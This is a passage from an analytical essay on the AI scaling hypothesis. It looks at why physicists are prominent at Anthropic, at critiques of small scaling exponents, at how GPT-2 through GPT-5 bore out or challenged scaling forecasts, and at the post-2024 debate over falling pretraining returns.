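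When Midha asked why he hired physicists, Amodei talked about raw talent and didn't mention skill at reading trends. He said that a newcomer to a mature field such as biology needs years to become useful, whereas in a young field prior knowledge can even be a disadvantage. He added that Anthropic had statistics showing that hiring physicists worked, but he didn't give them. If those statistics are right, they show that physicists do well at Anthropic, but not whether they forecast well.

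### The same habit without the degree

A physics degree is not necessary for making this kind of forecast, since many people without one do it, and several did it before Kaplan or Amodei.

| Person | Training | What the argument rested on |
|---|---|---|
| Ray Kurzweil, inventor and futurist | Computer science and literature | A century of growth in computing power per dollar |
| Shane Legg, co-founder of DeepMind | Mathematics and computer science | Growth in computing power and data |
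| Ilya Sutskever, co-founder of OpenAI | Computer science | Larger neural networks kept working better |
| Rich Sutton, pioneer of RL | Psychology, then computer science | Seventy years in which general methods that used more compute kept winning |
| Gwern Branwen, essayist | Not publicly known (the name is a pseudonym) | The improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3 |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI | Economics and mathematics-statistics | Growth in compute and efficiency from GPT-2 to GPT-4 |
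| Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI | Philosophy | Recent AI trends, extended year by year |

Legg has said that after reading Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* around 2000, he became convinced that computing power and data would both grow exponentially for decades, which would make any algorithm that could use them very valuable. Amodei was reading Kurzweil a few years later. So two founders of rival laboratories, Legg trained in mathematics and computing and Amodei in physics, were thinking about the same author's graphs long before deep learning worked.

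The measurements didn't require physicists either. Joel Hestness, who led Baidu's 2017 study of power laws, had trained in computer architecture. Diamos, a computer engineer who also worked on the study, told Kantrowitz that scaling was the most significant discovery he had ever seen. Jack Clark, a journalist before he joined OpenAI and then co-founded Anthropic, told Kantrowitz of the company's early days, "We could see the path to the models getting good."

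Some evidence does suggest a link to physics. Corinna Cortes, who extrapolated learning curves in 1993, had a master's degree in physics before she took a doctorate in computer science, and physicists had been working on such curves since about 1990. Physicists seem unusually common among people who treated learning as a curve with an exponent, though this is less clear among people who simply expected larger models to be better.

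People can believe in compute without believing in the present generation of models. Sutton, who wrote "The Bitter Lesson," now doubts that the industry is scaling the right thing. In Patel's paraphrase, Sutton objects that a system with the true core of human learning wouldn't need billions of dollars of data and specially built practice environments to learn how to use a spreadsheet. Hassabis and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, have also said that human-level AI will need further breakthroughs, and neither is a physicist.

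### Physicists who expect the lines to bend

Theodore Modis earned a doctorate in particle physics at Columbia and later became a forecaster. He has argued for years that Kurzweil's exponentials are the early part of S-curves. Growth along an S-curve is proportional both to the size already reached and to the room left below a ceiling, so it looks exponential at first, is fastest halfway to the ceiling, and then slows.

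An S-curve that starts at 1% of its ceiling is at first hard to distinguish from an exponential with the same initial growth rate. When the S-curve reaches 10% of the ceiling, the exponential is at nearly 11%, a difference few datasets could reveal. When the S-curve reaches 50%, the exponential is at 95%, and when the S-curve reaches 90%, the exponential is at more than eight times the ceiling.

Modis is right that early data can't rule out an S-curve. For the same reason, early data can't show where the ceiling is, so anyone who names one is also extrapolating. Modis did this himself in a 2002 paper. He fitted curves to milestones from the whole history of the universe, preferred the S-curve, and concluded that the growth of complexity had already reached its maximum rate. Kurzweil replies to this kind of argument that each technology follows an S-curve, but a new one takes over as the old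 one slows, so the sequence as a whole stays exponential. Both are extending curves drawn through the past, and their dispute is about trends over calendar time, not loss curves.

David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and a founder of the theory of quantum computing, makes a more basic objection. In his 2012 essay "Creative Blocks", he recalls seeing the year begin with "19" thousands of times, without exception. He was not surprised when it began with "20", because he knew how calendars work. By the same reasoning, even a long trend gives no reason to expect that it will continue unless someone can explain why it exists. Deutsch also argued that general intelligence in machines would need a philosophical breakthrough in understanding how minds create explanations.

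Amodei concedes much of this. He told Patel in 2023 that the success of scaling was almost entirely an empirical fact and that nobody had a satisfying explanation for it. But the objection applies equally to anyone confident that the trend line is about to bend, since that would need an explanation too. Engineers also often work ahead of theory. Roberts pointed out to Sequoia that people built many steam engines before physicists could derive thermodynamics from the motion of molecules.

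Roberts's view counts against the idea that physicists naturally expect trends to continue in a straight line. In 2024, just before he joined OpenAI, he said he imagined that scaling would "terminate" within five years. He expected money to run out before chips or land. The arithmetic supports him if nothing else changes. Amodei put the cost of a leading model in 2023 at $100 million, and six tenfold increases would raise that to $100 trillion, roughly the world's annual output.

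He thought the end of scaling might bring a utopia, another AI winter or a renewed need for ideas. He also thought that ideas and scale depended on each other. The transformer, for instance, was a good idea partly because it suited existing chips. He said he was going to OpenAI because he saw high leverage in going beyond scaling.

### The argument from small exponents

The most detailed attack on scaling from physics is Coveney and Succi's *The wall confronting large language models* (2025). They agree that loss has kept falling along a straight line on log-log axes as models have grown, but argue that the exponents are too small for this to be of much use. Coveney is a computational scientist at University College London, and Succi is a physicist best known for simulating fluids.

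Coveney and Succi start from the way scientists judge numerical methods. When a researcher uses the Monte Carlo method, which estimates a quantity by averaging random samples, the error falls with an exponent of 1/2, so cutting it to a tenth takes 100 times as many samples. Scientists consider that slow and accept it when nothing else works. With an exponent of 0.1, which Coveney and Succi treat as the optimistic value for language models, the same improvement takes 10¹⁰ times the resources, and with an exponent of 0.05 it takes 10²⁰ times. They conclude that no realistic amount of scaling can make language models reliable enough for science. By their formula, if data doubled every year, information would double only every ten years.

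The arithmetic is correct, but it treats the whole loss as error, including the irreducible part. At the Chinchilla exponent of 0.155, or the refitted 0.178, halving the reducible part takes about 90 or 50 times the compute. Cutting it to a tenth takes between 400,000 and 3 million times the compute, which is still a very large increase but more than ten trillion times smaller than 10²⁰.

Succi, Coveney and Hansen (2026), in *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents*, reply to this objection. They call the irreducible loss a pedestal and write the loss, relative to its starting value, as

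loss = p + (1 − p) / N^α

where p is the height of the pedestal and N is the amount of data or the number of parameters. They take α to be about 1/3, from the Chinchilla study. Then they calculate a running exponent, which is the slope of the total loss at each value of N. As N grows, the second term shrinks, the pedestal dominates, and the running exponent falls well below 1/3. Large models have long since passed that point, they argue, so the small exponents are the relevant ones after all.

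A low running exponent can mean either that a model learns very slowly or that it has almost nothing left to learn. With a pedestal of 0.1 and N at a million, for example, the loss is 0.109, of which only 0.009 is avoidable. The running exponent is about 0.03, which suggests that scaling barely helps, yet increasing N eightfold still halves the avoidable part. Halving the total is impossible because the pedestal alone is 0.1. Succi and colleagues regard a pedestal as an anomaly because a sound numerical method should reach the exact solution as its grid becomes finer, but a sentence with several reasonable endings has no exact solution. Their case would be stronger if much of the pedestal came from a defect in the models instead of from the text, and the fits alone can't show which it is.

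They also cite Kaplan's own work in their argument against him. In the theory he developed with Sharma, the slope depends on d, the number of dimensions of the space that the network divides up. A network with N parameters divides this space into small cubes with sides of length N^(−1/d). If the network approximates the target with a flat surface inside each cube, its error is proportional to the square of the side length. The loss is the square of the error, so it falls as N^(−4/d). For 100 dimensions, the approximate figure that Succi and colleagues give for language models, the exponent would be 0.04. Rough data, like the velocity of a turbulent fluid, would make it even smaller.

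They conclude from this that any dataset with more than 40 dimensions must have an exponent below 0.1. But they introduce 4/d as a lower bound on the exponent, and a lower bound of 0.04 is consistent with a true value of 0.3. The value of 1/3 that they take from the Chinchilla study is about eight times their theoretical estimate.

Even a correct exponent for the loss would not determine how reliable a system can be. Suppose a model has a one in ten chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, and a checker recognises correct solutions. With 50 attempts, the pair succeeds 99.5% of the time, although the model's loss hasn't changed. Such checking is often possible for proofs and computer programs, but not for historical judgements or jokes. Coveney and Succi say that systems in which a language model proposes steps and another component evaluates them are a productive direction.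 Their exponents come from pretraining, and they say that the performance of newer reasoning models is harder to quantify.

Resources also grow over time. Kaplan said in 2025 that better algorithms, more compute and more efficient operation were bringing gains of three to ten times a year. If the effective compute for training grew at that rate, a 90-fold increase would take between two and four years. Whether scaling is sustainable therefore depends on how long investors will pay and engineers can keep improving efficiency, which the exponent doesn't measure.

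The only part of the argument that holds up is that each further improvement takes far more resources than the last, and people who favour scaling accept that. Succi and colleagues would prefer AI that builds in knowledge of physics, which is the kind of work they do. *AI needs physics more than physics needs AI* (Coveney and Highfield, 2026) argues along similar lines, but it isn't independent support, because Succi edited it for the journal that published it.

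### Friends, luck and money

The physicists at Anthropic aren't independent cases either. Kaplan met many of the company's founders while he was a physicist, heard from friends that AI was becoming important, and said he was lucky to know the right people. He and Amodei had both held Hertz Foundation fellowships, which support doctoral students in science and engineering.

Anthropic then recruited more physicists. TMTPost's *这届AI大佬，都是学物理的* ("This generation of AI leaders all studied physics"), from November 2026, reports Daniela Amodei as saying that two thirds of the first 15 or so employees had doctorates in physics. The company called its recruitment and training route the "Physicist Pipeline". According to the same article, Dario Amodei put the number of physicists at perhaps 30 or 40 in August 2023. A few friends who agree about scaling and hire people like themselves can end up with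 this many physicists at their company, even if physicists in general have no special view of scaling.

The physicists who moved into AI also selected themselves. Kaplan left physics partly because he was frustrated by its slow progress. TMTPost reports similar stories about others. Misha Laskin was finishing a doctorate in theoretical physics when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a Go champion in 2016, and he dropped what he was doing to learn the methods behind it. Yao Shunyu, who had doubted that his work in physics made much difference to the world, spent two weeks as a postdoctoral physicist at Berkeley before joining Anthropic in 2024. Roberts told Sequoia that theorists had a feeling, close to dread, that the quickest way to answer a question in physics might be to work on AI and let it find the answer.

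People like this changed careers because they already expected AI to advance quickly. Colleagues who expected less of it stayed in physics departments, and interviewers don't ask them about scaling. Someone who looks only at physicists in AI laboratories will therefore find a strong association between physics and optimism, and could easily get the direction of cause wrong. When Sequoia's interviewer asked Roberts whether the number of physicists in AI was coincidence, herd behaviour or a real fit between the two subjects, he said it was all three. He noted that physicists who left academia used to go into quantitative finance, and later into data science. He attributed the fit to the quick exchange between theory and experiment in AI research, which physicists are used to.

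Luck matters even among those who joined early. Suppose that in 2015 ten groups of researchers each backed a different route to AI with equal confidence, and only one route worked. Someone who interviewed only the winners would find that they had all been early and confident, but couldn't learn from this whether confidence in 2015 predicted success. Patel opened his 2023 interview by calling Amodei one of the very few people who had seen scaling coming for years. Amodei was more modest. He said that his theoretical pictures of the future had mostly been wrong, and that being right about a tenth of such things is enough to put someone well ahead of many people.

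The leaders also have a financial reason to sound certain. Fortune (2025) described virtually the whole generative AI industry as built on the presumption that scaling would keep working, including Stargate, a data-centre venture that its backers put at $500 billion. Kantrowitz reported that Anthropic had raised nearly $20 billion by mid-2025, and TMTPost put the company's value at about $1.4 trillion on the day it was due to list its shares. In his 2025 talk, Kaplan advised a room full of founders to build products that don't quite work yet, because a future Claude 5 would make them work. He probably believed this, but it also gave the founders a reason to build on Claude.

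Commercial interest doesn't explain well where the belief came from, though. Amodei noticed smooth trends in speech recognition at least six years before Anthropic existed, when he had no company of his own to promote. Commercial interest explains more about what happened later. A laboratory that needs billions of dollars for its next model can't easily announce that it expects the trend to flatten, and investors are unlikely to back a founder who does.

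Training in physics is the best of these explanations for the form of the work. A theorist was plausibly more likely than most people to look for an exponent, plot everything on logarithmic axes and seek one curve that fit every model. Training in physics is a much weaker explanation for the expectation that the curve would continue, because people from half a dozen other fields shared that expectation and several physicists reject it. The forecasts that included dates were influenced more by Kurzweil and Moore's law than by training in physics.

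### A comparison that would settle it

No survey appears to have compared AI forecasts by the subject people trained in. Katja Grace and colleagues, who run the best-known surveys, question researchers who have published at leading AI conferences. In their 2016 survey, respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected machines to outperform humans at every task within about 30 years, while those who took it in North America expected this within about 74. Forecasts can evidently differ greatly with background. But these samples include physicists only if they have moved into AI, and those physicists are the most likely to be optimistic for reasons other than their training.

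A useful study would survey physicists and computer scientists inside and outside AI companies, matched by age, when they began following the field and whether they own shares in an AI company. It would include separate questions about loss, capability and dates. If physics training causes the habit, physicists in both settings should extrapolate the trends further than computer scientists in the same setting. If physicists who already believed in AI moved into it, those in AI companies should expect more of AI than those in universities, but about as much as the computer scientists they work with. If financial interest causes the habit, forecasts should vary with shareholdings, regardless of what people studied.

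Even then, people might have changed their minds after joining a company. Researchers could avoid this problem by asking new doctoral students for forecasts and following them for ten years, but that would be slow. A quicker test would leave out AI. Researchers could show physics and computer science students the same unlabelled graphs, some from true power laws and others from curves that are about to flatten, and ask them to predict the next few points with a range of uncertainty. A few hundred students could do this in an afternoon, and their answers would show whether the physics students extend straight lines further than the computer science students, and whether they are better at noticing when a line is about to bend.

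## Did the years 2019 to 2023 bear out the scaling hypothesis?

OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, GPT-3 in 2020 and GPT-4 in 2023, and each release tested predictions made from smaller models. Forecasts of loss were very accurate, but forecasts of ability are harder to judge because few people wrote any down beforehand and developers changed more than the scale of their models.

### GPT-2, a bad translator

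In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) tested whether a model trained only to predict text could also do tasks it hadn't been specifically trained for. They trained four models on 40 gigabytes of text from about 8 million web pages. The largest, GPT-2, had 1.5 billion parameters. To test translation, they gave GPT-2 some English sentences with their French versions, then a new English sentence and an equals sign, and treated whatever it wrote next as the translation.

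The results were poor. GPT-2 scored 5 out of 100 for translating English into French on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. This was slightly worse than replacing each word with its equivalent from a word list. It scored 11.5 from French into English, while the best system trained without paired translations scored 33.5. Its summaries of news articles scored barely higher than three sentences picked at random from the same article, and it answered only 4.1% of a set of factual questions correctly. Radford and colleagues described its performance as "far from use-able" in practice.

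Other details in the same paper were more promising. The researchers had tried to remove all foreign-language pages, so GPT-2 had seen only about 10 megabytes of French, roughly 500 times less than comparable systems used. GPT-2, the largest of the four models, correctly answered 5.3 times as many factual questions as the smallest. Scores rose with model size on most tasks, and GPT-2 was still improving when training stopped.

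Amodei, a co-author, paid more attention to the trend than to the scores. He told Midha that some people saw a bot that translated really badly, while he and his colleagues saw something they could keep scaling up. In another example from the same period, he told Patel that if he typed in a list of house sizes and prices, the model would continue the pattern, in effect doing a rough linear regression that nobody had taught it.

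Amodei remembers giving 50% odds of success in 2019, which he says was much higher than anyone else's estimate. One outcome can't show that a 50% forecast was right, but it can favour that forecast over a lower one. If most researchers would have said 5%, success would favour Amodei's forecast by ten to one. But the success he was discussing with Patel was "a country of geniuses in a data center", and nothing that happened by 2023 could have settled whether that will be achieved. He now gives it a 90% chance within ten years.

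### GPT-3 and the old line

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Brown, Mann and colleagues trained eight models ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, each on 300 billion tokens. Their co-authors included Kaplan, McCandlish, Henighan and Amodei. The largest model, GPT-3, was about 117 times the size of GPT-2 and took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations to train.

The loss stayed close to the earlier line for two more orders of magnitude of compute. The new fit had an exponent of 0.048 instead of 0.050, a difference that changes the loss by less than 1% over a hundredfold increase in compute. Because the team used a new mixture of text and fitted the line again, the result tested the earlier line's slope better than its height.

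Many people had expected the gains from scaling to shrink. In 2020 Yonatan Bisk and colleagues noted that doubling the size of the best model had raised its score on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, by only 1.5 points. They argued that expanding hardware and data by orders of magnitude was "not the path forward". GPT-3 was about ten times the size of the larger of those two models and scored 8 points higher, or about 2.4 points per doubling. When Brown and colleagues rewrote the test as a fill-in-the-blank exercise with a few worked examples, the score rose by another 10 points without further training. Even the essayist Gwern, a supporter of the hypothesis, admitted in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) to having thought the curves were already starting to bend.

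GPT-3 translated much better than GPT-2, scoring 32.6 into French and 39.2 into English on the tests where GPT-2 had scored 5 and 11.5. Some of that improvement came from the data, since 7% of the words in GPT-3's training text were in languages other than English. Comparing the eight models gives cleaner evidence because they all trained on the same text. On most tasks, their scores rose fairly smoothly with size.

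There were exceptions. Arithmetic improved abruptly between the 13-billion-parameter model and the largest one, an early example of the jumps later debated as emergent abilities. GPT-3 did no better than chance at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. On English exams for high-school students it got 47%, against 90% for the best specialised system. Amodei told Midha he was really surprised that GPT-3 could write simple Python programs, since Python made up at most about 1% of its training data. So he had expected the loss to fall, but had not expected this ability.

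Gwern recalls in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022) that the consensus at first was that the GPT-3 paper was disappointing, but within about two years people were calling the result obvious. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a report on a workshop about GPT-3, says some participants found it remarkable that such abilities came merely from scale. Several of them expected the trend to continue. One compared the work to a particle accelerator experiment because it needed so many people with different skills.

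The online essay *larger language models may disappoint you*, by a more careful sceptic, accepts that loss will keep falling but predicts that larger models still won't be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not. They would get better at writing text that sounded like abstract reasoning, but this would be of little use. This is a better sceptical position than Bisk's because it denies only that lower loss leads to greater ability. To test it, researchers needed tasks on which sounding right isn't enough, such as writing programs that have to run.

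### Images, video and mathematics

Later in 2020, Henighan and colleagues found power laws in images, video and computer-generated mathematics problems, which was evidence that language was not a special case. For images shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels, their formula gives a billion-parameter model a loss of about 600 per image, of which a better model could remove only about 4.

They also checked whether the last small reductions in loss mattered. When they trained their image models further to name the object in a picture, the larger models kept doing better, even at sizes where the loss on predicting images had nearly stopped falling. A flat loss curve therefore doesn't always mean that a larger model will be no more useful.

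The mathematics results were less encouraging. Larger models did better on problems harder than those in their training data, but only by as much as their scores on ordinary problems implied, so size gave them no additional ability to generalise. The researchers fitted all these curves after the runs had finished, so the study did not forecast the pattern, though it showed that the pattern was widespread.

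### GPT-4, predicted in advance

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a real forecast. Shortly after the training run started, researchers fitted a curve to smaller models that had used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute:

loss = a × C^b + c

Here b is negative, and c is the irreducible loss that the 2020 formulas for language had left out. The researchers used no partial results from GPT-4. They measured the loss on OpenAI's internal code, which they had kept out of the training data, and GPT-4's final loss matched the curve with "high accuracy". The report gives a graph but no figure for the error.

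Extending a curve by a factor of 10,000 can produce large errors. In the earlier hypothetical example, leaving out the constant made the straight-line prediction about a quarter too low at that distance. So OpenAI's result is good evidence that its researchers had the right kind of formula and could train models consistently at very different sizes.

They also tried to predict an ability. HumanEval is a set of 164 short programming problems, each with tests that the finished program must pass. For a group of problems, the researchers assumed that

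average of −ln(pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

where α and k are positive constants. If that average falls from 2 to 1 to 0.5 as compute grows, the typical pass rate rises from 14% to 37% to 61%. They fitted the formula to models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute and recorded their predictions before training ended. They left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups by difficulty. The published graph shows only the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. Four of the other groups were almost as good, but on the easiest problems GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

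This was a narrower success than the loss forecast. The method only works on problems that small models solve at least occasionally, so it can't predict when a model will first solve a problem that no smaller model can. OpenAI published no advance forecasts for the results that made GPT-4 famous. GPT-4 scored around the top 10% on a simulated bar exam, where its predecessor GPT-3.5 had been in the bottom 10%. It got 86.4% on the exam questions in 57 subjects where Chinchilla had scored 67.6%. But it solved only 3 of 45 hard problems from a programming website, and it got 2 out of 5 in a school exam on English literature.

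Amodei made the same distinction to Patel in 2023. He said the loss can sometimes be predicted to several significant figures, which people don't expect to see outside physics, but specific abilities are very hard to predict. He compared this to the weather, where averages are much easier to forecast than conditions on a particular day.

OpenAI kept GPT-4's size, compute and training data secret, so outsiders cannot check the ratios. A company can also choose which of its forecasts to publish. Still, GPT-4 solved 67% of the HumanEval programming problems on the first attempt, compared with 48% for GPT-3.5, and programs that pass tests are hard to dismiss as text that merely sounds like reasoning. The improvement counts against the prediction that larger models would achieve little.

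### Gwern's case for scaling

In a 2020 essay, Gwern argues in detail for the strong scaling hypothesis. Gwern thinks larger networks develop more sophisticated behaviour because this is the easiest way to do well on large amounts of varied data.

To show why, Gwern follows a model as it learns English, measuring its loss in bits per character. An untrained model needs 8 bits. Learning which letters are common reduces that to about 5, and learning to spell reduces it to 3 or 4. At around 2 bits the sentences start to make sense, and people manage about 0.7. If a model hasn't learned gender, it has to guess between "he" and "she" in a 70-character sentence about a woman, which adds one bit, or about 0.014 bits per character. Any reader would notice a wrong guess, but it hardly affects the average. Learning to track whether someone in a story is still alive reduces the loss by even less.

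Gwern concludes that the last small reductions in loss are the ones that require understanding. A model that predicted text as well as a person could do any job that consists of writing.

The same arithmetic supports the sceptic's reply to Amodei about rare but important tokens. Gwern answers that once a model has learned the easy patterns, it can improve only on the hard tokens. The argument then depends on whether training will ever get that far. The essay says it might not, because there might not be enough text in the world or because models might keep absorbing trivia without learning to reason. Amodei gave Patel a similar explanation for why scaling might someday stop working. The tokens that matter for a skill such as advanced programming might be so rare that other text outweighs them in training.

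GPT-3 persuaded Gwern because it had learned to pick up new tasks from a few examples, though its designers had trained it only to predict text. Gwern mistakenly wrote that GPT-3 halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73, but the first figure is in bits and the second uses natural logarithms. In natural-log units, GPT-2's loss was about 2.3, so the reduction was about a quarter. If anything, this helps Gwern's argument, because a smaller fall in loss brought the new abilities.

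The essay's forecast for a future GPT-4 has a worse problem, which is that its formula leaves out irreducible loss. Gwern extended the power law over another thousandfold increase in compute and got a loss of 1.24, but the later fits to DeepMind's text put the irreducible loss alone at 1.69 or 1.82. This limit varies between collections of text, and OpenAI never published a comparable loss for GPT-4, but 1.24 was probably unattainable.

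### Marcus's case against it

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of neural networks, published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in the magazine Nautilus in 2022, a year before GPT-4 came out. He says that word prediction improves smoothly with scale but is not the same as comprehension. His best argument is that a system can be good on average and still fail badly in rare cases. He gives the example of a Tesla in self-driving mode that met a person holding a stop sign in the middle of the road. It recognised neither the person nor the sign, and the driver had to take over.

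Marcus believes the remedy is to combine neural networks with symbols. A program that contains the rule x = y + 2 gives the right answer for every value of y, whereas a network trained on examples may fail on values unlike the ones it has seen. He points to a 2021 competition to play NetHack, a game that creates a new dungeon each time, so players can't memorise the map. A purely symbolic program beat the best deep learning entries by three to one.

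He also warned that scaling laws, like Moore's law, were "mere observations that might not hold forever", and that the industry might already be close to diminishing returns. He cited work from DeepMind and Google in which larger models became more fluent but no more trustworthy.

Some of his other evidence was weaker. When he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis asked GPT-3 to continue a story about someone who had added a spoonful of grape juice to cranberry juice, the model wrote that the person drank the mixture and died. Gwern replies to such examples that sampling can prove that a model has some piece of knowledge but not that it lacks it, because a better prompt might bring out the right answer. Both positions are reasonable, because a single bad failure is a reason to hesitate before trusting a model with a car but is weak evidence about what the next model will be able to do.

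### How their claims turned out

| Claim | By the end of 2023 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Gwern: loss will keep falling along the curve | Held, once the formula included a constant | In dispute since 2024 |
| Gwern: GPT-3 is unlikely to start an arms race | Wrong | The race has grown |
| Marcus: scaling may already be near its limits | Wrong for loss and most exams | In dispute since 2024 |
| Marcus: scaling falters on reasoning and common sense | Mostly wrong | Overtaken, since AI systems have proved theorems that were open for decades |
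| Marcus: larger models are no more truthful | Partly right | Better, but not solved |
| Marcus: AI has not replaced any radiologists | Held | Marcus judged it still true in 2024 |

Gwern predicted the progress of models better than the behavior of companies. In the 2020 essay, Gwern wrote that Google and DeepMind did not believe in scaling, which may have been fair, but by 2022 both were building very large models. In the 2022 follow-up, Gwern expected the big tech companies to be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their models directly. OpenAI released ChatGPT six months later, and its rivals rushed to release their own chatbots. Gwern later called this forecast the most important wrong prediction.

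Gwern had also expected models to grow to trillions of parameters, and to solve WinoGrande, a test of common sense about pronouns, by the time they reached 10 trillion. By 2022, after Chinchilla, Gwern instead predicted that parameter counts would stop rising. GPT-4 scored 87.5% on WinoGrande, up from 77.7% for GPT-3 but below the human score of 94%. The WinoGrande forecast is hard to judge because GPT-4's size is secret.

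Marcus reviewed his own essay in *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*, published in March 2024. He acknowledged "obvious and immense progress" and said he would soften the title slightly, but judged most of his claims still true. His list of claims omits the most testable one, that deep learning might already be running into scaling limits. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense about everyday events, GPT-3 had scored 79.3%. A year after his essay, GPT-4 scored 95.3%, almost matching the human score of 95.6%. He also wrote that driverless cars had seen no commercial rollout, although Waymo had been selling driverless rides in Phoenix since 2020.

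He says that the essay was really about why scaling would not be enough for general intelligence, and he repeated this in a later interview with Communications of the ACM. That is a fair description of most of the essay, and GPT-4 didn't disprove the claim. OpenAI itself warned in its report that the model still invented facts and made reasoning errors. But someone who read only the essay's title in 2022 would have wrongly expected the next model to disappoint.

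### Was it scale alone?

By 2023 the weak scaling hypothesis had passed a serious test. Loss had fallen as forecast over several orders of magnitude of compute, and models with lower loss could do more. The strong hypothesis was still untested, because GPT-4 was far from general intelligence and other things had changed besides scale.

In 2022 OpenAI trained a version of GPT-3 on examples of people following instructions (instruction tuning), and then applied reinforcement learning from human feedback. This made the model much easier to use and led to ChatGPT. OpenAI also trained GPT-4 with human feedback, and credits that training with making the model more truthful and better behaved, which partly supports what Marcus said about size and trustworthiness. Amodei told Patel in 2023 that values were not guaranteed to emerge with scale, because predicting text teaches a model facts about the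 world but doesn't determine what it should do.

GPT-4's exam results, however, came mainly from pretraining. It did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions before and after the later training. OpenAI had also changed the pretraining data by adding part of the training set for GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, so scale alone did not produce the rise on that test from 57% for GPT-3.5 to 92% for GPT-4.

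Amodei had been unsure about this. He told Patel that when he first looked at GPT-3, he thought it had already captured the essence of language, and he wondered whether adding RL would be more efficient than scaling up further. He was surprised by how much models still gained from more pretraining. His 2017 memo had already listed RL objectives and data quality among the things that mattered. That makes his version of the hypothesis more plausible than one about size alone, but also harder to refute, because he can count an improvement from better data or RL as support for it.

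The broad forecast also proved correct despite an error in one of its formulas. OpenAI had chosen GPT-3's size using the 2020 rule for dividing compute between model size and training data, which DeepMind corrected in 2022. According to the refitted Chinchilla constants, the best model for GPT-3's compute would have had about 53 billion parameters, less than a third of GPT-3's size. A model of the right size could have reached the same loss with about 40% less compute.

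## Have returns to pretraining fallen since 2024?

Returns to pretraining shrink even when scaling trends hold, because each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by less than the one before. Since 2024, critics of scaling have made the stronger claim that the newest large models did worse than developers had expected from the trend in earlier models. Checking this claim requires each model's loss and training compute. From 2023 the leading companies kept both secret for most of their models, so for more than two years people argued from leaks, interviews and the reception of products.

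### Reports of a slowdown

On 9 November 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's next large model, known inside the company as Orion, had improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Some employees doubted that it was reliably better at programming. Four days later Bloomberg reported that Orion had fallen short of OpenAI's hopes and that a new version of Google's Gemini was disappointing the people building it. Bloomberg also reported that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus had beaten the company's older model in tests, but by less than staff had expected given its size and cost.

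These accounts came from unnamed employees who were comparing models with their own expectations, and they included no loss figures. The jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was also hard to match. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI, estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, some 65 times as many as GPT-3. If Orion used ten times as much compute as GPT-4, as outsiders generally assumed, the increase was only a little over half as large on a logarithmic scale, and the scaling law would predict a smaller improvement.

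The critics' best-known supporter was Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI in May 2024 to found Safe Superintelligence. In the same week as the leaks, he told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. That December, at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, he said that pretraining as people knew it would end because compute keeps growing while the supply of text does not. "We have but one internet," he said. In November 2025 he told Patel that the years from 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that the field was now returning to an age of research, only with bigger computers. He doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything.

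People listened to Sutskever because he had done as much as anyone to start the era he was declaring over. But he gave no measurements, and his company, which had far less computing power than OpenAI or Google, could compete only if new ideas mattered more than size. His remark about a hundredfold increase is also consistent with the scaling law of 2020, under which such an increase lowers the loss by only about a fifth.

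### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It charged developers $75 per million tokens of input, 30 times the price of GPT-4o, its standard model at the time. By OpenAI's figures, GPT-4.5 did much better than GPT-4o, answering 71% of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly, against 54%, and 37% of the problems in a school mathematics competition, against 9%. But o3-mini, a small model that OpenAI had trained with RL to reason at length before answering, scored 80% and 87% on the same two tests. Many users liked GPT-4.5's writing but did not think it was worth the price. OpenAI stopped offering the model to developers in July 2025.

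GPT-4.5 had lost to a cheaper way of getting better answers, but that doesn't mean it had failed to improve on GPT-4. The people who trained it thought it had improved as the scaling laws predicted. In a conversation OpenAI published in April 2025, Alex Paino, who worked on the model's pretraining, said the team had set out to build a model ten times smarter than GPT-4. He meant a tenfold increase in effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms), and he thought they had achieved it. He and his colleagues also said data was becoming more of a limit than compute.

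GPT-5 followed in August 2025 and disappointed many people who had expected a leap like the one to GPT-4. Epoch AI estimated a month later that GPT-5 had used less training compute than GPT-4.5, breaking the pattern of earlier GPT models. Epoch's researchers attributed this to RL on a smaller model giving OpenAI more improvement per dollar than further pretraining, and to the company's hurry to release something. They expected GPT-6 to use more compute again.

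If the estimate is right, OpenAI didn't use more pretraining compute for GPT-5, so the model didn't test what more would do. That choice does show that in 2025 OpenAI thought it had better uses for the money. An investor might reasonably call that a falling return, since investors compare each use of money with the alternatives. But the loss curve could have been unchanged, and pretraining could become the better investment again once RL became more expensive.

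### How much text is left?

The data limit in Sutskever's remark about the single internet can be estimated. In 2024, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI put the stock of usable public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens, and projected that developers would use all of it between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued. Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, a run of 10²⁶ operations needs about 18 trillion tokens, and a run would need about 270 times as much compute to use the whole stock. By this calculation, no developer was close to the limit in 2024.

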